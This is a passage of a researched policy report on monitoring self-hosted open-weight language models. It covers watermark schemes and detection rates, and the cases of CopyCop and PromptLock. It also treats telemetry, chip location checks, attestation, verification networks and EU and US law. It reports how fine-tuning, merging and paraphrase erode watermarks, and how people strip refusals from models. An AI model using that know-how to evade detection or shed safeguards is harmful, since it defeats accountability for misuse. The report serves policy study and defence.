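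Short texts give much weaker evidence. A 40-token message with the same proportion of listed tokens, 26 of 40, has a z-score of only 1.9. About one in 25 unmarked messages of that length would score at least as high.

### Why self-hosted models usually leave no mark

Some large hosted services now watermark the text they generate. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and that Anthropic has announced a watermark based on it for every Claude model released after 2 August 2026. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens and uses a secret key to choose among them. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version on two open-weight models. It affected the quality of prose no more than a change of random seed did, but detection on code was close to chance.

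A host could also learn who requested a text by giving each customer a different watermark key. Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information, but Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders cannot check how a host assigns its keys.

Both the green list and SynthID-Text add their mark when software picks a token from the probabilities the model has calculated. A hosting company runs that software itself, but people who run a model on their own machines choose the software, so their text is marked only if the program they use adds the mark. Text can therefore be unmarked even when nobody is trying to hide its origin. Finding Anthropic's mark in an email would suggest that someone had used a hosted Claude model to write or edit it, but finding no mark would not show that a person wrote it.

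### Marks inside the weights

A developer can instead build the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces marked text in any ordinary program. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) describe their scheme in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* as the first of this kind. A developer can also train a model to imitate the output of one that uses a green list.

*GaussMark*, by Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), needs no extra training. The developer adds a small random number to each weight in one layer and keeps the list of added numbers as the secret key. To test a text, the detector calculates how a small change in each original weight would affect the text's probability. It then checks whether the key tends to push the weights in directions that make the text more likely:

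score = (key · gradient) ÷ (σ × length of the gradient)

The gradient is the list of those effects, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers. Suppose the layer had only two weights, with a key of (0.02, −0.01), a σ of 0.01 and a text whose gradient was (3, −4). The sum would be 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The gradient's length would be 5, so σ times the length would be 0.05 and the score would be 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2. About one in 44 unmarked texts would score 2 or higher.

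This probability is valid for any text written independently of the key, whether by a person or another model, which is important if someone could be accused because of the result. Detection requires the key and the original weights, so investigators need the developer's help. As with any mark in a public release, a match identifies the model but not the user.

Marks in the weights also don't help trace models that are already public, because anyone with an unmarked copy of Llama or Qwen can keep running it. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) acknowledges that its method cannot be used on a model whose original weights people can already download.

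### How well the marks survive

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic test of these marks. The researchers marked Llama 2 7B by several methods, altered the marked models and tried to detect the marks in the models' output. The table shows the share of texts they detected with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of unmarked texts.

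| Change to the marked model | GaussMark | Green list learned through training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Merged half and half with the unmarked original | 68% | 50% |
| Fully fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 48% | 35% |
| Fully fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 29% | 22% |
| Fully fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 66% | 55% |

Each test used 100 texts of 200 tokens, so a figure near 50% could be off by about ten percentage points, but the pattern is still clear. Quantisation is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same, so it also preserves the mark, while further training can gradually remove it. The mathematics results look better partly because the researchers looked for the mark in news text. Detection was significantly worse in mathematical text.

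The good result for quantisation matters most for private use, since most people who run models at home use quantised copies. But Gloaguen and colleagues did not test below 4 bits, because the quality of the text fell too far. Their results don't cover the 2.5- and 3-bit files that newer methods such as NariQ have made useful.

As with heritage tests, a 5% false alarm rate is far too high for searching a large collection.

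#### Results from 2026

OpenStamp changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into scores for each token. It switches between several green lists according to the meaning of the text, so a paraphrase tends to keep the mark. At a stricter false alarm rate of 1%, Bakshi and colleagues detected the mark in essentially all texts from 4-bit and 8-bit copies of two models. After another model paraphrased the marked texts, they detected it in 91% of the texts from one model and 79% from the other.

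After a marked Llama model was fine-tuned to follow instructions, OpenStamp detected all of its news texts but only 70% of its replies to instructions, which are closer to what people want from a chatbot. OpenStamp also lacks GaussMark's statistical guarantee, because the typical score of an unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. They detected 86% to 95% of OpenStamp texts after 8-bit quantisation or the removal of 30% of the weights, but only 29% on one model and 12% on the other after 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning. Their texts had only 64 tokens, compared with 200 in the original study, which probably explains part of the difference in results. They found no false positives in 500 texts from each unmarked model, but the true rate could still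 be about one in 170.

Shekhar and colleagues also worked out why some changes damage the mark more than others. To a first approximation, the average evidence per token changes by the covariance between how much the mark raises each token's score and how much the later change raises it. If fine-tuning mostly lowers the scores of tokens that the mark favours, the covariance is negative and the evidence shrinks. Rounding errors that are unrelated to the mark have a covariance near zero.

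Watermarks may be easier to protect against merging than against fine-tuning. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulated a merge at every step of training a watermark into a model. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average. By comparison, detection of the GaussMark watermark fell from about 89% to 34% in a half-and-half merge. Fine-tuning the marked models for German or mathematics still reduced detection in that subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%.

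### Leftover text, seized machines and malicious programs

Investigators can sometimes infer the use of a local model even when the text has no watermark. In May 2024, the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russia-linked network of fake news sites, which it calls CopyCop, had published articles that still contained instructions to a language model, including one to take a conservative stance against the Macron administration. Such instructions show that the operators used a model and what they wanted from it, but not where it ran.

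That December, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, which it accused of producing election disinformation for Russian military intelligence. The Treasury said the centre had built its own server for generative AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not block its work, and that Russian military intelligence helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The Treasury did not name the model, but Recorded Future, which links the CopyCop network to the same centre, reported in September 2025 that the network was using self-hosted versions of Llama 3 altered to remove refusals. Few operations get this much attention from both a government and a security company.

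Records on a seized computer can give police evidence of which model a suspect used and what the suspect asked it to do. Some chat programs keep a history of conversations, and some image programs store the prompt and the model's name inside each picture.

Malicious software can also contain clues about which model it uses. In August 2025, the security company ESET described PromptLock, a ransomware program that sent prompts to OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model through Ollama. The program did not include the model's weights, but analysts could read the prompts and the model's name in its code. ESET had found no attacks that used PromptLock, and researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype, not a criminal incident.

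In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, reported finding 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. They also read the users' discussions of how they made the images. The foundation concluded that offenders could legally download all the tools they needed and generate any number of images offline, with no opportunity for detection. The count therefore leaves out any images that people kept on their computers without posting them.

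### Linking altered models to criminal services

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from the models and looked for services that used them. The researchers collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". Many had incomplete descriptions, so the researchers mapped how the models and training datasets derived from one another. They labelled some of these by hand and trained a neural network to infer the remaining labels from descriptions and connections. It classified 11,598 models as uncensored, meaning they lacked effective safeguards against harmful requests. That is close to the number of altered models that 10a Labs later counted by another method.

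The classification seems fairly reliable. The researchers tested 84 of the flagged models and confirmed that all of them were uncensored. On average, models in this group answered 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. But an uncensored model was not necessarily made for crime. The most downloaded model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a general-purpose model that its developer released without safeguards, so its almost 20 million downloads don't measure criminal demand.

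Lin and colleagues looked for uses of these models in three places:

| Where they looked | How they identified the model | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Websites offering uncensored AI services | Settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic | 52 services using flagged models |
| GitHub | Searches for model names, then a manual check of the code | 229 applications using flagged models |
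| Three underground forums | Searches for model names, then a manual check of the posts | 32 listings that mentioned 61 flagged models |

One of the websites, Muah.AI, had renamed its models, but the researchers identified them from users' discussions on the chat service Discord. On the forums, 20 of the 32 listings advertised applications. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a local alternative to paid criminal chatbots.

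The study provides weaker evidence of crime than its title suggests. It classed 43 of the 52 websites as malicious, but most of these offered sexual role-play, which can be legal when it involves only adults. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. On GitHub, the study classed only 14 of the 229 applications as malicious, and most of the others were local chatbots and similar benign tools. The websites are hosted services, so their operators may be able to see what customers ask. The GitHub applications and the forum instructions are better evidence about private machines, though neither shows how many people used them.

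The study's figures also suggest how well marks in the weights might survive in altered models. About three-quarters of the flagged models were compressed copies of others, and compression would probably preserve a mark. But of the 2,912 that people had made by training, merging or editing the weights to remove refusals, 81% came from training or merging, which weaken marks most in tests. Many makers used LoRA, which damaged marks less than full fine-tuning did in tests by Gloaguen and colleagues. In tests by Shekhar and colleagues, however, the detector missed most OpenStamp texts after LoRA training.

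### Why incidents cannot show how common misuse is

These cases prove that some people misuse self-hosted models, but they cannot show how many do. Known cases are not a random sample of all use, because investigators look for harm and usually find only the harm that reaches other people.

The number of reported incidents depends both on how many people misuse models and on what share of those cases investigators discover. Suppose a million people run models at home. If 1,000 of them commit crimes with a model and investigators discover 1% of those, the public learns of ten cases. The public also learns of ten if only 20 people commit such crimes and investigators discover half, even though misuse is then one-fiftieth as common. A rise from ten cases to twenty could likewise mean more crime or more investigators.

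The known cases also overrepresent offenders who are easy to notice. CopyCop's operators published their work on public websites and left instructions in it, whereas a careful fraudster who sends a few emails may never attract notice. Misuse of hosted models is also easier to find because the hosts keep records, so a higher number of published incidents involving hosted models would not show that criminals prefer them. Mandatory incident reports do little to correct this bias, because a developer cannot report misuse that it never hears about.

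Harmless use is even less visible. A doctor who summarises notes on a computer in the surgery produces no incident report and probably no forum post. Lin and colleagues' GitHub figures are unusual because they include benign applications, but 14 in 229 is not a rate of misuse, because the researchers searched only for applications with flagged models and criminals have good reason not to publish their code. The 11,598 models flagged as uncensored are less than 2% of the language models on Hugging Face, which already had over 700,000 in 2024, though the researchers call their count a lower bound.

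A random sample of text could avoid part of the problem if developers put marks in their weights. Researchers could estimate how much public writing came from a marked model without identifying anyone:

share from the model = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the posts a model wrote and 1% of all other posts. If it flagged 1,890 of 100,000 randomly chosen posts, the model would have written about (0.0189 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 1% of them. Researchers could then read the flagged posts and estimate how many were harmful, after allowing for false alarms. But if most people used fine-tuned copies of the model, and this lowered the detection rate to 30%, the same count would mean that the model wrote about 3% of the posts. The method would also miss unpublished text, including most of what people write on private machines.

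## Monitoring at the computer, the cloud provider and the chip

Watermarks and incident reports reveal that someone used a model only after the text or the damage has reached other people. The company that rents out the machine, the user's employer, and the makers of the machine's software and chips could notice a running model earlier, though few of them can see what it writes.

| Place | Who observes | What they can usually see | Test case |
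|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The provider | The customer's name and payments, and the machine's location and load | The small firm's rented server |
| Work computer | The employer | Installed programs, model files and running processes | None, unless the small firm lists its own server |
| Application or operating system | Its maker | Software versions, device details and counts | The phone, and sometimes the rented server |
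| Data-centre chip | The chip's maker, and possibly a government | The chip's identity and rough location | The rented server, if the provider takes part |
| Network of many owners' machines | The coordinator and other members | Addresses, and whether members did the right calculation | The twenty volunteers |

Only the hobbyist can monitor the open home server well, because Ollama logs the time and internet address of each request. Nobody except the student can observe how the offline laptop is used.

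### Customer checks and usage records

A cloud company knows far more when it runs a model for its customers than when it rents them a machine on which they run their own. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen of them have commercial building blocks already in use, such as token counts for each request, account logs and limits on request rates. Google, for example, documents a standard 90-day tier of abuse monitoring.

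That rating means only that a large provider already uses the technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater repeated seven of them, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

The small firm in the example rents a server, so few of these mechanisms apply to it. Amazon's standard monitoring of rented machines covers processor load, disk activity and network traffic, but customers who want figures for memory or graphics chips have to install an extra program. A provider could use such data to guess what a server is running. If a new server fetches 4.9 GB from Hugging Face and then works in short bursts during office hours, it may well be running a small language model, but the download size wouldn't show which one, because many models come in files of about that size.

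Ansari warns that methods of identifying capable models by the computing power they use will go out of date, because better techniques keep reducing the amount needed.

#### Checking who owns the customer

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) judged in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to keep up with new ways of spreading AI training over several sites. Since then, US export policy has given some data centres a strong reason to check their customers.

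A US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

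To comply, a data centre has to find out who owns its customers, but not which models they run or what they use them for. A customer with a German parent company raises no problem under this condition, whichever model it uses. The rule therefore only improves knowledge of who the customers are, and only at some large providers.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. A manager at a US hardware seller with a hub in Malaysia complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced further compliance requirements (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

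### Inventories of work computers

An employer can inspect the computers it owns. Security teams can use osquery, a free tool, to query thousands of computers as if they were a database. The tool can list installed programs, running processes and the ports they accept connections on, and it can calculate a file's hash. A company looking for local models could search for processes listening on port 11434, Ollama's default, and for large files whose contents begin with the letters GGUF.

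A GGUF file starts with a description that normally includes the model's name, architecture and quantisation. An inventory can therefore often identify a converted copy even if its hash is not on any list. The description may be wrong, but most employees have no reason to change it.

The bank that copied one download to 1,000 offline laptops could list every copy in its own inventory if the laptops report over its internal network.

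An inventory can also include models that nobody at the company chose. Google's Chrome browser can download a small model, Gemini Nano, for built-in features, though administrators can prevent this with a policy setting. If a company counted every machine with a language model on it, most of those machines might be there only because Chrome had downloaded one.

Inventories cover only the machines an employer manages, so they miss an employee's own laptop. They can show that a model is present or running, but not what an employee uses it for. To learn that, the employer would have to record prompts, which raises much stronger privacy objections.

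### What applications and operating systems send to their makers

#### Programs that run models

Telemetry differs widely between programs. vLLM, which runs models on servers, sends anonymous usage data to its developers by default, though users can turn this off with one setting. According to its documentation, the data includes the cloud provider, the type and number of graphics chips, the model's architecture and the quantisation method.

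Suppose the small firm runs vLLM with its default settings. vLLM's developers learn that somebody is running a quantised model with the Llama architecture on a particular cloud provider's servers, but not who. The cloud provider knows the firm's name but not the model. Together they could answer three of the four questions about this server, but neither knows what the firm's customers ask.

Programs for personal computers tend to send less data. GPT4All asks for permission before collecting usage statistics, and asks separately before sharing conversations. LM Studio's documentation says that chats and documents stay on the user's machine and the program needs an internet connection only for tasks such as finding and downloading models or checking for updates.

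Even an update check gives the software's maker an internet address and a version number. The maker could use these to estimate how many installations are active, but not which models they run. Ollama may have arrived at its figure of about 10 million developers a month this way.

#### Windows

The maker of an operating system may be better placed to count installations than the maker of any one program. Microsoft divides Windows diagnostic data into required and optional data, and the required data includes the name, publisher and version of installed applications. Users of the Home and Pro editions can turn off only the optional data, while organisations with the Enterprise or Education edition can turn off both.

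Microsoft could therefore probably estimate how many connected Windows computers have Ollama or LM Studio installed. This estimate would be far more representative than a scan for exposed hosts, because it would include computers behind home routers. But it would count installed programs rather than models, and some of those programs may never have been run.

#### Models built into phones and browsers

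The phone in the example reports a daily count of requests but none of the text, and real products also treat usage data and text differently. On Android, a system service called AICore runs Google's built-in models. According to Google's documentation, AICore has no direct access to the internet and keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing a request. Google also says that Chrome's built-in model processes prompts on the device without sending them to Google. These promises cover the model's inputs and outputs, but the phone or browser may still send other usage statistics, which have their own settings.

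A manufacturer can even learn totals without getting a reliable answer from any single phone. Suppose its software checks whether each phone's owner used the model yesterday. Half the time, chosen at random, the phone reports the true answer. The other half of the time, it reports "yes" or "no" at random. If a share p of owners used the model, the expected share of "yes" reports is:

share of "yes" = 0.5 × p + 0.25

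If 30% of phones report "yes", then p = (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 10%. With a million phones, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. But a "yes" from one phone is weak evidence about its owner, because only a quarter of the phones that report "yes" belong to people who used the model.

Apple describes a related method for finding popular requests to its emoji generator. It applies only to people who have agreed to share analytics. Methods like this are well suited to measuring adoption but, by design, useless for investigating one person.

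### Where a data-centre chip is

Governments and chip makers are also developing monitoring to check whether chips have left the places where export rules allow them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has a free service called Fleet Intelligence that reports the health, identity and location of its data-centre chips. Martin reported that it covers more than 100,000 of them. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use the service. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

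EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the service uses data from the server and the delay in its communications. Delay limits how far away a chip can be, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within one millisecond is at most 100 km away, so it cannot be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A slow reply proves much less, since busy networks and indirect routes also cause delays. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, that this method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not always from Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city just across the strait.

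#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check. The House Rules Committee's July draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods, including inspections at the customer's site, certification by a US-based company that keeps control of the chips, and measuring the delay to a trusted server. An August draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the Commerce Department one year to require location checks on covered chips before anyone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country.

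The industry has disagreed about whether this is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement about neoclouds makes it harder to argue that checks in data centres are infeasible, though it does not show how reliable they would be.

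Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The Business Times reported in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that the House's final version of the defence bill included it by 9 December, and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

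#### Why location checks say little about private models

The drafts cover advanced chips sent abroad, but not ordinary laptops or chips that stay in the US. The US restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China in 2023, so the final definition might include the strongest gaming cards. Even then, it would leave out most computers that can run a small model.

A location check also doesn't show what a chip is computing. A chip in an approved data centre passes the check whether it is running Llama, training a weather model or doing nothing. If the small firm's provider used Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia could confirm that the server's chip was where it should be, but would learn nothing from this about the firm or its customers.

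### Proving what a chip runs

Attestation can show what software a machine is running. It relies on a protected area of the hardware that holds a secret key. When the machine starts a program in this area, the hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash with the key. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the expected program. If the program checks the hash of the weights before loading them, the outsider also knows which model file is running.

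The small firm could use attestation to show its customers that it runs the model it advertises, without revealing anyone's prompts. A differently quantised copy of the model would have a different hash, so it would need its own entry on the list of expected files.

Ansari estimates that attested inference is two to three years away. Google already sells machines with protected areas, and Nvidia documents a similar feature for its H100 and B200 chips. But none of the four companies in the study offered attestation as part of its service for running models. Ansari attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology.

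### Networks that share the work

The twenty volunteers split one large model among their machines. Petals, an early network of this kind, works much the same way. It warns users that strangers' machines will process their data and recommends a private network for anything sensitive.

Such networks are often slow, because an ordinary language model has to pass data through every machine in turn to produce each new token. If each of the twenty machines adds 30 milliseconds, a token takes 0.6 seconds and a 300-token reply takes three minutes.

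In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) describe a different type of model that produces the whole reply in one pass through the machines. They tested it at sizes of up to 75.8 billion parameters across three computers on the public internet, all with data-centre chips. The test measured how well the system could serve a model of that size, not how good its answers were. It is early evidence that the delay can be reduced, but it does not show that home computers can already do this well.

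In the example, the coordinating program has a list of the volunteers' addresses, so its operator can see where the model runs. Kryś and colleagues point out that members of a network could in principle coordinate among themselves, which would leave no obvious point at which to intervene or hold anyone accountable. When they wrote in 2025, no training network had become fully decentralised.

#### How VeriLLM checks the work

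Customers of such a network cannot see whether its members ran the promised model or a smaller one that costs less to run. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, propose a way to check. Six of the ten researchers work at a company called Gradient. The check has five main steps:

1. The machines that run the model sign a short code calculated from their intermediate numbers, so they cannot change those numbers later.
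2. Other members act as verifiers. They put the prompt and the finished reply through the promised model in a single pass.
3. A random draw decides which intermediate numbers to compare.
4. If the numbers differ by more than a set margin, the system penalises the member responsible. The margin allows for small rounding differences between types of chip.
5. If somebody disputes the result, a new random group of verifiers repeats the check once.

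Comparing a random sample is usually enough. If 10% of the intermediate numbers were wrong, 30 random comparisons would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one error. Running a different model changes nearly all the numbers, so even a few comparisons should reveal it.

Wang and colleagues estimate that verifying a reply takes about 1% of the computation used to generate it. Verification is faster because the verifier already has the whole reply and can process it all at once, like a prompt.

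However, the 1% figure cannot apply to every request, because the paper's formula sets this percentage equal to the prompt's share of the combined length of prompt and reply. It is 1% for a 10-token prompt and a 990-token reply, but 50% if they are equally long. The guarantee also depends on most verifiers in the whole network being honest.

#### The right model, but for whom?

VeriLLM checks a computation, which can assure customers that they got the model they asked for. It does not establish who the customers are or why they wanted the reply, so a fraudulent email passes the check if the promised model wrote it.

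The check can reduce privacy because verifiers need the prompt and the reply. Some verifiers might recognise a fraudulent email, but they could not tell from the check who requested it or whether anyone sent it.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by proving, without revealing the prompt, that a model produced a reply. Wang and colleagues say existing methods often take hours for one inference, and Ansari expects practical versions for large models in roughly five to ten years.

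### Releases that keep a tie to the developer

A developer can let people run a model on their own machines and still keep some control by releasing it in a restricted form. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this.

| Method | What the user gets | What the developer keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware locking | A model that runs only on certified hardware | Control over which machines can run it | Specialised, secure hardware |
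| Split inference | Some of the model's layers | The other layers, on its own server | Communication for every token |
| Encrypted inputs | An encrypted model | The only means of preparing inputs for it | So much computation that only very small models are practical |

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so the developer can limit where it runs. But the developer cannot see from the lock alone how often people use the model or what they ask it. Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware locking would suit the fast-changing field of open models, and smaller developers may not be able to afford the hardware.

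With split inference, the user's machine and the developer's server each do part of the calculation. The developer can count requests, and it can end access by switching off its server. Some designs also let the developer read the prompts, and some researchers are working on versions that keep them private.

This approach is slow because a model that writes one token at a time has to contact the server for each one. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the model can produce at most 20 tokens a second, however fast the user's computer is. Researchers also do not yet know how well the developer's layers stay secret in large models.

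The third method uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. In a simplified version, the developer encrypts numbers by multiplying them by a secret number, 7. The numbers 2 and 3 become 14 and 21, and the user's computer adds them to get 35. Dividing by 7 gives the right answer, 5, although the computer never had the original numbers. Real schemes are far more secure and complicated.

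Casper and colleagues describe a release in which users hold an encrypted model, but only the developer can encrypt inputs for it, so every question has to go through the developer first. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion.

None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. Users also lose some of the main benefits of local models, such as working offline. Casper and colleagues see these arrangements mainly as possible stages before a full release, during which the developer can watch for unexpected uses. Once the developer publishes the complete weights, these arrangements no longer restrict anyone who has them.

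### The isolated computer

Ansari's figure of 15 mechanisms is based on ratings from commercial providers, and Ansari states that a model on a consumer machine with no network supervision has no shared means of monitoring. The figure therefore does not show that monitoring inference is largely a solved problem.

The study also tested the mechanisms against different opponents, and found 17 of the 20 inadequate and none adequate against a state that runs models on its own servers. The student has far fewer resources than a state, but the main reason applies to both. Account logs, token counts and output filters are part of a provider's platform, which someone who runs a model independently does not use.

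For isolated machines, Ansari falls back on controlling the chips. The chip controls under way in late 2026 concern the location of data-centre chips. A similar scheme for consumer hardware would leave out the computers people already own if it began with new machines.

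## Laws, licences and the dispute over watching private computers

A government could fill some of the gaps in technical monitoring by requiring people to report the models they run. The main AI laws in the EU and the US require reports from developers and other companies, but not from someone who runs a downloaded model at home for private purposes.

### What EU law requires after an open release

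The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. A provider is a person or company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free and the provider is based elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. A common estimate for language models is:

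training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ floating-point operations, so even a model small enough to run on a laptop is over the threshold.

Providers normally have to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, exempts providers of models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from both duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

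The exemption makes little difference to tracking, because the documents it lets developers omit would describe the model rather than its users. If it ended, the authorities would learn more about how developers train and test open models, but not where any copy runs.

The conditions for the exemption may even discourage developers from keeping lists of users. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer that demands personal data loses the exemption, just as if it had demanded payment, unless it uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A developer may also verify users for safety reasons, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It could therefore probably collect email addresses to warn people about a security flaw, but not to advertise its other products.

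#### Models with systemic risk

Open models lose the exemption if they have what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, but the provider can argue that the model is not among the most capable. Article 55 also requires the provider to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

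Models that fit on a laptop will often stay below this threshold. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but that standard rises as the leading models improve. By the time a laptop can run a model with a given ability, the leading models have usually improved further. A small model could therefore match one that had systemic-risk status a year earlier without receiving that status itself.

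#### People who modify a model

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would mean further training on about 5 trillion tokens. A hobbyist who fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens uses less than a millionth of the original computation.

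The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Ordinary quantisation involves no training, and people can remove a model's refusals with very little training. Most of the altered models that 10a Labs counted therefore probably fall outside the rule. This is a serious weakness in measuring change by computation, because a modification that uses little computation can make a model much more dangerous.

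However, the one-third test is only indicative, and the guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission could still argue that someone who removed the safeguards from a very capable model had significantly changed its systemic risk. That person would then have to document the change and take on the duties for models with systemic risk, but would not have to identify who downloaded the new version.

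#### Private users and possession offences

*Article 2* exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from the duties of "deployers", the Act's word for users. The European Commission's *Recital 13* page gives the word the same meaning. The student who runs a model from a memory stick therefore has no duties under the Act. The friend who supplied it probably has none either, because the guidelines count supplying a physical copy as putting a model on the market only if it is the first supply of that model in the EU and part of a commercial activity.

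The doctor who summarises patients' notes and the small firm with the rented server are both deployers, because their use is professional. Deployers have duties for certain uses. If a company screens job applicants with a high-risk system, for example, the Act provides for it to report serious incidents. But deployers have no general duty to tell anyone that they are running a model.

| Who | Main duties under the AI Act | Would this show where copies run? |
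|---|---|---|
| Developer of an exempt open model | Copyright policy and summary of training content | No |
| Developer of an open model with systemic risk | Those, plus documentation, notification, risk reduction and incident reports | Only if the developer learns of an incident |
| Someone who modifies a model substantially | Documentation of the change, and more if the original had systemic risk | No, but it would show that the derivative exists |
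| Someone who quantises or lightly fine-tunes a model | Usually none | No |
| Someone who runs a model for private purposes | None | No |

Criminal law can still make a private copy or its output illegal. In the UK, it is an offence to possess AI-generated child sexual abuse images even if nobody shares them. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for possessing a model made or adapted to generate such images. A possession offence lets police act when they find a copy but does not help them detect copies on private computers.

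### Incident reports depend on what developers hear

*Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

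A hosting company may learn this from its own logs. The developer of a downloaded model has to wait until somebody notices the harm, recognises the model and makes the connection public. The code suggests that providers look for evidence in software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media, and give people a way to report incidents. These sources mostly reveal offenders who left public traces.

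State laws in the US have the same limitation and cover fewer models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold but below California's. A developer covered by the Californian law must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

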